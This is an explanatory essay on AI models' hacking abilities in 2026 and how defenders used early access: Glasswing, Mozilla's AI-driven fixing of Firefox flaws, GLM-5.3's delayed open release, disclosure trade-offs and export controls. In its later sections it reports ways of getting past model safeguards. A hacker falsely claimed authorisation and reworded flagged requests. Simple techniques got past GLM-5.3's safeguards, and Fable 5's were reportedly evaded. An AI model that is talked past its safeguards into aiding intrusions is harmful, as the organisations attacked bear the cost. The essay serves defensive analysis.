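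Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. By early October, Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports by its own count. A month later the figure was 3,225, because Anthropic had found many duplicates and withdrawn some other reports. Maintainers had presumably already spent time on some of the about 1,700 reports removed.

The models tend to rate bugs too highly, which makes their severity ratings less useful for deciding what to fix first. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. At those rates, a maintainer who receives 20 reports would see about 18 marked high or critical, and would have to read nearly all of them to find the ten or so that deserve the rating.

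The next delay is writing the patch. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so the typical time for all flaws would be longer.

Organisations that control their own code can patch it faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans customers' code and suggests fixes, businesses used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws by the same date. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview, so the comparison suggests that a better model was not what open-source projects needed most, although the 2,100 flaws may have been easier to fix.

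Every patch also needs testing to confirm that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Anthropic's researchers let an AI agent check its own patches by trying to trigger the original bug again and then running the project's existing tests. A project with few tests can't rely on this method. Companies that use the software often test the patch further before installing it on thousands of machines.

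Installing a patch can take longer than any other step. One of the patched flaws, in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. A router that contains wolfSSL stays vulnerable until its manufacturer builds an update with the fix and the owner installs it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or no longer supports that model, the owner has to replace the router or keep it away from anything important.

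Slow fixing was less dangerous when few people could work out what a fix was for. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn small public clues into working exploits, which makes it harder to keep a flaw secret while maintainers prepare a patch. The patch-gap experiments on Firefox support this argument. A maintainer with a hundred reports may therefore do better to finish and release ten fixes than to leave a hundred half-finished changes in public code.

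### How Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in a month

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, avoided most of these delays. Its collaboration with Anthropic grew out of a capability evaluation and began before Mythos Preview was public. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, and wanted a harder test. They first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws. It did well, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so they asked it to find new ones.

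Opus 4.6 reported a serious memory error in Firefox after 20 minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked them to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash first. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. According to Anthropic, those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in 2025. The researchers submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla fixed most of the issues in Firefox 148.

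Mozilla next built its own system, which Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes. It works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers and automated signals pick out files that are likely to contain flaws.
2. Copies of the model work on separate virtual machines, each searching one file and writing a test that triggers any bug it finds.
3. The system runs the test, which removes most reports of bugs that don't exist.
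4. Mozilla compares the result with known bugs, rates it and assigns it to an engineer.
5. Engineers write, review and test a patch and ship it in a release.

Mozilla developed this system with Opus 4.6, so when it got access to Mythos Preview it only had to change the model. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found, of which 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases.

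| Source of the April fixes | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods, such as automated testing with random inputs | About 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. If January 2026 was like 2025, Mozilla fixed between 360 and 500 bugs in the 14 months before April, so it fixed more than a year's worth of bugs in April alone.

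The new model can't explain the whole increase. Monthly fixes had already more than doubled in February, when Mozilla and Anthropic were using Opus 4.6. Mozilla then improved its system and searched more of the code while also moving to a better model, and it credits both changes. To separate their effects, Mozilla would have to run both models on the same files with the same budget.

Few organisations could copy this quickly. Mozilla already had a large system for automated testing, which its engineers extended to run the models. More than 100 people contributed code, and many worked long days. Mozilla also owns the code, so its engineers didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept a fix, and Firefox updates itself on most users' computers. A small open-source project may have none of these advantages. But other software companies can, like Mozilla, build the system with a model already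 on sale, then switch to a better one when it arrives.

Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to successfully attack every version of Firefox they tried that autumn, so the 423 fixes did not make the browser safe from AI-written exploits. Fixing more flaws leaves attackers fewer to exploit, but each fix also gives them a clue they can use until users have the new version. Mozilla would therefore gain more from fixing flaws faster if it also kept the changes private until release.

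Most of the 423 bugs would not, on their own, have let an attacker take over a computer, because an attacker usually needs several flaws, including one that breaks out of the browser's sandbox. Mozilla gives a high severity rating to crashes that look dangerous and does not normally build an exploit to check. Some of Mozilla's earlier defences also held. Mozilla saw in its logs that the models repeatedly tried and failed to use an escape route that its engineers had closed with a design change. That change protected against a whole group of bugs, including any that nobody had found.

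### Vetted access and a two-week delay

OpenAI also gave defenders a head start through a trusted-access programme, which it began in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacks. Developers can maintain this kind of control for as long as they keep the model closed.

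Anthropic gradually expanded access beyond a small partnership. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 through Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access because users can't ask for an exploit. The company also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. In October it created three levels of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

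Z.ai could give defenders only a temporary advantage, because it planned to let everyone download GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it gave selected security partners access to the more sensitive abilities and held back the weights while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It released the weights on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

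With the announcement, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of high or critical severity. Partners had submitted many of the findings, including 1,364 from the security firm Clouditera and 325 from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Four days after the announcement, Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the flaws and was keeping the rest secret. These counts don't show how many flaws the partners helped to fix.

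Two weeks is too short to fix many new flaws. If a partner had found and reported a serious flaw on the day of the announcement, the average patching time that Anthropic gave in May would have put the patch on 28 August, the day the weights came out. Users would still have had to install it. If they waited for a service on the schedule of Windows Autopatch, most would have received the patch a week later, and the service would have forced the last restarts on 8 September. Partners who had found flaws before August had more time.

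Two weeks is long enough to install existing patches, disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, and require two-factor authentication for remote access. A security team that read the announcement could have done all three without access to GLM-5.3. Cornelißen writes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. If Z.ai mainly wanted time to strengthen the model's safeguards, the results were poor. When Fasano and colleagues tested the safeguards a month later, simple techniques got past them most of the time.

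Glasswing's first partners had about ten times as long, but that was still short for software maintenance. Maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw, so the deadline for any flaw reported to them after 30 May fell after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. To get the full benefit of a five-month head start, partners had to find and report flaws in the first two months.

### What organisations can do with notice alone

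Most organisations have no early access and don't write the software they use. Official advice to them has changed little, and still includes patching faster and practising how to respond to a break-in. In May Anthropic emphasised measures such as secure default settings, two-factor authentication and comprehensive logs, because these protect an organisation even if a patch arrives late.

A hospital that read Anthropic's announcement on 7 April had 143 days until GLM-5.3's weights came out. If 30 of its systems were reachable from the internet and staff needed only 18 of them, it could start by disconnecting the other 12, which would remove 40% of the places an attacker could try. This might take a few days and would work even against undiscovered flaws.

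Shortening the patching deadline takes longer, mainly because a faulty update can stop a hospital's systems just as an attack can. A hospital can reduce that risk by installing each urgent patch on 5% of its computers in the morning and on the rest that night if nothing has broken. It would need a few months to set this up, agree on who can approve a restart and practise undoing a bad update. It could then keep using this process after the next model appeared.

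Replacing old systems takes longer than a five-month warning allows. If the hospital needed a year to replace the computer that controls a scanner, it could put that computer on a separate network in the meantime and let it communicate only with the machines that store its images. The warning would still be a reason to order the replacement in April, since later AI models will be more capable.

Recovery is worth practising because some attacks will succeed anyway. Suppose the hospital finds in a rehearsal that restoring its records would take 20 days, then cuts that to 6 days by storing its backups differently. If each day without records costs $100,000, the change would save $1.4 million in an attack. With a 5% chance of such an attack each year, it would save an average of $70,000 a year.

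Organisations that do write software can also search it for flaws with models already on sale. To help them, Cisco has published the design of its system for evaluating security flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes groups of companies that have joined together to protect open-source software. A team should plan its repairs before it starts searching. Cornelißen's small scanning project checked all 120 findings before reporting them, and maintainers have fixed 80%. He has an interest in presenting his method well, and his sample of 15 projects is small, but the result suggests that maintainers respond better to a few well-checked reports than to a flood.

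It is much less clear how many ordinary security teams changed their plans or budgets because of the warnings. Anthropic says Glasswing prompted many other organisations to search their code, but gives no number. The 2,100 Claude Security patches came from businesses that had already chosen to pay for an AI product.

A survey could help if it asked about specific changes, because a manager who says that AI threats are now "a priority" may have done nothing about them. It could ask how many days the organisation took to install critical patches in March and how many it takes now, how its security budget changed, and which warning, if any, led to these changes. Surveying the same organisations before and after a warning would be even better, because people tend to remember their past plans as more sensible than they were.

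### Did early access prevent attacks?

Early access directly prevented harm in at least one case, when Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account. Most of Glasswing's work concerned software flaws, where it is harder to know what would have happened otherwise, because an attacker might have found a particular flaw the following week or never.

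VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, one of them in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers. But the number would also be low if developers had fixed dangerous flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

Mosk's finding about the firms with early access is more encouraging. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. But the number of exploited flaws matters more to those firms' customers, and the share can fall even if that number doesn't. If attackers exploit six of 100 flaws before the programme and six of 300 afterwards, the share drops from 6% to 2% while the number stays at six.

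The partners were also unusual. Anthropic chose organisations with important software, and many already had large security teams. They might have improved faster than others in 2026 even without Mythos Preview. A fair test would compare them with similar organisations that did not have access during the same period.

The expansion in June offers a rough version of that test. Researchers could count the flaws attackers exploited in the first 50 organisations' products between April and June, work out how that number had changed since the start of the year, and compare the change with that for the 150 organisations still waiting. The comparison would work best between software companies of similar size, because the June group included many water and power suppliers, which attract different attackers. It would also need to continue into the autumn, because most fixes take months to reach users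 and GLM-5.3 became available to attackers only at the end of August.

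## Benefits and risks of telling defenders

Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws while almost nobody else had access to Mythos Preview. But anything a developer tells defenders can also reach attackers. Whether disclosure helps depends on what each side learns and what each can do with it.

### The case for early disclosure

Policy researchers had proposed arrangements like Glasswing before any model was this good at hacking. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed reporting dangerous AI abilities the way security researchers report software flaws, to the developer before the public. The proposal has three roles. A finder, such as an AI company or an outside tester, discovers the ability. A coordinator, preferably in the US government, judges how serious it is and passes the report on. Defenders, such as the agency responsible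 for the power grid, then have as long as possible to respond before the public hears about it.

Their imagined example is close to what happened in 2026. In the example, a company finds partway through training that its model can exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, tightens its own security and helps federal agencies use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. In 2026, defenders had less than five months, and most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched when that time ran out.

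O'Brien and colleagues think the plan can work if attackers either don't know that the ability exists or can't get a model that has it. Anthropic gave up the first condition when it announced Mythos Preview, and relied on the second. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, so neither condition held for writing exploits at close to Mythos Preview's level.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the period before an ability spreads when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests lengthening it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying their spread a little. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommends that developers share early signs of a dangerous ability as soon as they notice them, before releasing the model. For example, a developer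 could tell defenders when a model first gains some control over a browser's memory, without waiting for it to write a full exploit.

Differential access means giving defenders an ability earlier or more fully than others. A developer can promote a low-risk ability to everyone, limit a riskier one to verified users, and keep the most dangerous ones for a handful of organisations. The best candidates for early access, such as operating system makers, can keep the model secure and protect many other people. Refusing everyone is also risky, because attackers may get a similar model elsewhere while defenders have nothing to match it.

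All these proposals assume that defenders gain more from the information than attackers do. This is most likely true when attackers need more than the information to act. If a company announces that its closed model can write exploits from patches, a hospital can start patching faster the same day, while a criminal still has no such model. But if the company publishes the location of an unpatched flaw, the criminal may need nothing more to attack, and the hospital can do little until someone writes a patch.

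### Four things a developer can disclose

| Disclosure | What defenders gain | What attackers gain | Best first audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general score | A reason to change budgets and deadlines | A hint about which models are worth using | Everyone |
| A private threat assessment | Likely attackers, targets and dates | Knowledge of what defenders expect, if it leaks | The organisations at risk |
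| Access to the model | A way to find flaws in their own systems | The same ability, if they get in | Vetted users |
| A specific vulnerability | A chance to fix it | A target until users install the fix | Whoever can write the patch |

A general score is the safest result to publish. Someone who reads that Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine doesn't learn how to repeat the result. Publishing the prompts and agent software too is riskier, because an attacker could use them with another model. But without those details, other researchers can't check the result as easily. Testers can instead give the full method to a government institute, which can check the result, and publish only the score and the test conditions.

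Publishing scores helps attackers more when the model is open-weight than when it is closed. Defenders can use AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro as a warning, but criminals can also use them to choose which model to download. Criminals could probably have learned this from developers' advertising anyway. Z.ai, for example, promoted GLM-5.3 with its hacking scores.

A private threat assessment can be much more specific than a public one. A water company might learn that a model can attack its brand of pump controller and that a known group has been looking for such controllers. If the assessment leaked, the group would learn that it had been noticed, and perhaps which of its other targets nobody was watching. Outsiders also can't check whether a private assessment was right. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, notes that cybersecurity already has better-developed structures than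 biology for sharing such information.

Access to the model lets defenders search private code and test their own networks, which no outsider could do for them. It also carries the most risk if the wrong person gets access, because that person can search for unreported flaws. Services such as Claude Security reduce that risk by giving customers only the results, but customers have to trust the developer with their code.

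### Why scores can be public when flaws cannot

Managers need very little detail to make budget decisions. The $50,000 measure discussed earlier is worth buying if the chance of a $1 million loss is above 5%. A company that estimates the chance at 3% should not buy it. If published test results raise that estimate to 10%, the company should buy the measure, which will save it $50,000 on average after its cost. The company doesn't need to know which flaws the model found. Thousands of other companies can make the same calculation from the same public score without qualifying for a private briefing.

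Disclosing a specific flaw is different because usually only the maintainer can fix it. Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 machines, the patch takes 14 days to write, and an attacker with a good model needs one day to write an exploit. If the finder publishes the flaw immediately, all 10,000 machines are open to attack for 13 days. If the finder tells only the maintainer, most attackers won't learn about the flaw until the patch comes out.

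Secrecy still carries a risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw during those 14 days. It also needs a time limit, because a maintainer who faces no deadline may never fix the flaw. If attackers are already using the flaw, the finder should usually warn users sooner so they can switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine.

### Showing attackers what is possible

Attackers learn from an announcement that a method works, which can save them from wasting time on one that doesn't. The announcement can also encourage other AI companies to train for the same ability. O'Brien and colleagues worry that people who discover an ability and have no trusted way to report it may post about it and accidentally alert malicious people.

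By 2026, attackers had plenty of signs besides published scores that AI was useful to them. The spies used Claude in 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Google doubted that the criminals behind the AI-written zero-day exploit had used that model. Neither case suggests that the attackers needed a published score, although the evidence rarely shows an attacker's reasons.

Disclosure would be riskier if a model invented a type of attack that no security expert had thought of, because even a general description might be enough for a skilled group to copy it. The developer could then publish the score but share the method only with those who can build a defence. Anthropic's announcement mostly concerned known kinds of attack carried out faster and more cheaply, so it gave away less.

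### False alarms and fatigue

A security team that prepares for several attacks that never come may ignore the next warning. False alarms can be common even when the test is fairly good. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models greatly increase the danger to a company. A test raises the alarm for 90% of those models, and for 20% of the rest:

1. The 10 dangerous models set off 9 alarms.
2. The other 90 set off 18 alarms.
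3. Only 9 of the 27 alarms, or a third, are correct.

If the company waits for a second, independent test to confirm each alarm, about 8 correct alarms and 4 false ones remain. About two thirds of the alarms are then correct, but the company misses about two dangerous models instead of one. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because different tests often share the same weaknesses, such as using networks without defenders.

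In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that many AI companies' danger thresholds rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are weakly connected to real-world evidence. They recommend Bayesian networks, which link several uncertain factors and update the overall risk estimate when new evidence arrives. A network might combine an AI model's score with signs that criminals are using the model and data on how well existing defences work. They demonstrate the method on phishing, where such data are easier to find than for attacks by autonomous agents.

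Legal duties to report could make the problem worse. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to report too much if they fear punishment for staying silent. They point to the CyberTipline, a US service that has struggled to handle reports of child sexual abuse material. A coordinator would need clear rules about what to report and enough staff to discard weak reports before they reach a hospital or a bank.

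False alarms do little harm when the recommended action, such as faster patching, is useful anyway. Past warnings about AI and hacking have underestimated the speed of progress more often than they have overestimated it, so a team that ignored them all would have done badly.

### Neglecting ordinary weaknesses

CSIS argues that defenders who fixate on AI-written zero-days and neglect existing attack methods risk "preparing for the wrong fight". It cites Palo Alto Networks, which found that identity weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and accounts with too many permissions, played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. A hospital that lets staff log in from home with only a password would probably do better to spend $100,000 on fixing that than on detecting new kinds of exploit.

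This is a good objection to a warning that mentions only the most impressive thing a model has done. But most official warnings have asked for basic measures, and CSIS also recommends faster patching. It points out that many of Mythos Preview's most damaging exploits combined several flaws, so a defender can stop such an attack at any one of them. Limiting what each account can reach, for example, helps against both a new exploit and a stolen password.

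The November discovery of exploit_agent, which turned patches into attacks, weakens the claim that AI-written exploits are a distraction, but passwords are still as important as before. Anyone warning an organisation should advise it to protect its logins first, if it hasn't already, and then to shorten its patching deadlines.

### Commercial interest in alarming claims

AI companies have reasons to make their models sound dangerous. A frightening announcement advertises how capable a model is, and the same company can sell defences against it. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that leading AI companies depend heavily on investors' confidence, and that some of their announcements about dangerous models look like attempts to spread fear, uncertainty and doubt.

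OpenAI, for example, combined the two roles in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The 10 August announcement warned that defenders had little time left to prepare, and introduced a new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and two levels of access to the company's Daybreak programme for defenders.

But the warning was well timed, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four days later and released its weights before the end of the month. A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. AISI had run its own tests of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment later confirmed that an open-weight model could write serious exploits. A security team can give more weight to a claim when someone who doesn't sell the model has reproduced it. It can also check what the warning recommends, since recommending free measures benefits the seller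 less than recommending its own product.

Companies can also gain from keeping quiet about a dangerous ability, since disclosing it may lead to delays, bad publicity or government restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues list several such reasons for silence, including the fear that trade secrets will leak once a company has shared them with officials. A policy that penalizes exaggeration but not silence would therefore reduce false alarms but leave defenders facing more threats without warning.

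### Small organisations and poorer countries

Early access usually goes to large companies, because they have important software and can keep the model secure. A small water company may be an easier target, but often has nobody who could run the model or fix the flaws it finds. *Sovereign by necessity?* makes the same point about countries, arguing that a state whose attackers have the best models and whose defenders can't get them is in a similar position to an underfunded organisation with old computers.

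Supporters of restricted access reply that fixes also reach organizations that can't use the model themselves. If Mozilla uses a model to repair Firefox, a clinic in a poor country gets the same update as a bank in New York. This works well for popular software that updates itself, but it doesn't help with the clinic's badly configured server, its locally written booking system or a scanner whose manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Securing those takes people on site, and a list of flaws from a better model might only add to their work.

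OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September 2026, offers $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support to organisations that protect essential services around the world. If this were split equally among 100,000 organisations, each would get $10,000 worth of support. That could pay for a useful review of a small network, but not for a permanent security specialist. Part of the sum is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so its value depends on the prices OpenAI sets and whether recipients have time to use the products.

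Later that month OpenAI offered access to the government of Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. Ukraine clearly needs the help and has experienced defenders. The offer shows that a company can extend access beyond rich countries, but the company also decides which country gets it first. Plainly written public warnings partly solve this problem, because a clinic can follow them without asking for permission.

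### Leaks from a restricted group

Every organisation with early access gives attackers another place to break in. If each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking access or information, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 200 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing after June, it is about 87%. The 1% is only an example, but the risk grows quickly with group size even when every member is careful.

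Lists of unpatched flaws and the model's weights need the strongest protection because nobody can take them back once they leak. The damage from a stolen password to a closed model is easier to limit, because the developer can cancel the password and check what the thief did with it.

Developers can reduce these risks without excluding most defenders. They can tell each maintainer only about flaws in that maintainer's own software, so one leak doesn't expose everyone. They can require two-factor authentication and watch for unusual requests, such as one from a hospital's account for exploits against a foreign power station. They should also decide in advance which leaks would lead them to publish an emergency warning.

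### Who controls the warning

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take away defenders' access to AI models overnight. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

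| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires licences. Anthropic disables Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores worldwide access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too, because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed abilities such as finding zero-days and writing exploits. If so, the government had a serious reason to act. Bove (2026) reports that officials spent the next two weeks working with Anthropic, and Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards. Lutnick said in a statement quoted in Fox Business'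 *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that his department had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong people.

Outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented any attacks. The government had not made it public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, and had published no criteria for such a decision. The time defenders lost is easier to estimate. On 12 June, they had 77 days left before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A team that depended on Fable 5 to search its code lost 19 of those days, or a quarter.

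The order also gave other countries a reason to distrust American models. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares this to satellite navigation, where the possibility that the US might deny others its GPS signal helped persuade Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. Governments that react to the order in the same way may choose open-weight models because nobody can switch them off, but attackers can get those models too.

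In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI faced a softer form of control the same month, when it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Security teams outside that group mostly had to wait for access.

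Companies can also cut defenders off by mistake. After introducing Daybreak Blue, one of its two access levels, OpenAI removed some individual users because of a fault in its identity checks. It apologised and called this "our error", but told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. In a forum post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user reported being approved and using the service for more than a month before losing access. OpenAI's support staff confirmed the fault and recommended a new application, which the system then rejected. This is one person's account, and OpenAI has not said how many others the fault affected, but it confirms the fault and the lack of a guarantee on its help page.

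A researcher halfway through checking a serious flaw could lose time this way. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, wants public rules for early access, including who is eligible, instead of case-by-case favours. The rules should also let rejected users appeal to a person and give existing users time to finish urgent work unless there is evidence of misuse.

Putting a government coordinator in charge would solve some of these problems. The Federation of American Scientists warns that defenders may not get enough time to prepare when no agency is clearly responsible for responding to a type of AI threat. But governments also attack computer systems. The US National Security Agency used one Windows flaw from at least 2012 until Microsoft fixed it in 2017. A coordinator that shares staff or goals with an intelligence agency may be tempted to delay a warning. Companies and foreign allies would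 therefore have more reason to trust an independent coordinator with fixed deadlines for passing reports on.

### Is restriction pointless?

In June, two weeks after the export order, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) called the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Its main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions and left the details to the models. He told them that the companies had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations, and he got past those by rewording his requests. Uren thinks the same man could now do as well with an open-weight model on his own computer.

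Toner explains that a permanent restriction becomes harder to enforce because the cost of matching a model's abilities falls quickly, even if the first model to have them may have needed an enormous computing cluster. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until officials have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even controls on nuclear weapons, which depend on a scarce material that can be tracked, have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also notes that restrictions block useful as well as harmful work, and become less practical as more companies build advanced models.

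These arguments are strong against relying on restriction for years, but weaker against a delay of a few months. The hacker Uren described carried out fairly ordinary attacks, and older models were good enough for them. Attackers who wanted an open-weight model that could write exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview had to wait until two months after Uren's article. Toner opposes permanent restriction but supports keeping the newest models private for a while, provided that defenders use the time.

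The value of a delay depends on how long defenders' projects take. Suppose 1,000 hospitals start to improve their patching on the day of a warning, and 300 need two months to finish, 400 need five and 300 need ten.

| Time before attackers get the ability | Hospitals that are ready |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 |
| 2 months | 300 |
| 5 months | 700 |
| 8 months | 700 |
| 10 months | 1,000 |

Giving defenders five months instead of two protects 400 more hospitals, but extending that to eight months protects no additional ones. Hospitals that wait a month before they start preparing lose much of the benefit, so a government that restricts a model should immediately tell defenders what to do with the extra time.

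Toner also warns that defenders could have very little time if someone finds a way to make already public models much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to doing this with the extra training that produced GLM-5.3. Restrictions on American companies could not have directly prevented that.

A restriction is most useful when it delays attackers more than defenders. The June order may have stopped attackers who would otherwise have tricked Fable 5, but it did not cover Z.ai or Moonshot, and it took the models away from defenders everywhere. Glasswing kept Mythos Preview from most attackers while letting selected defenders work with it.
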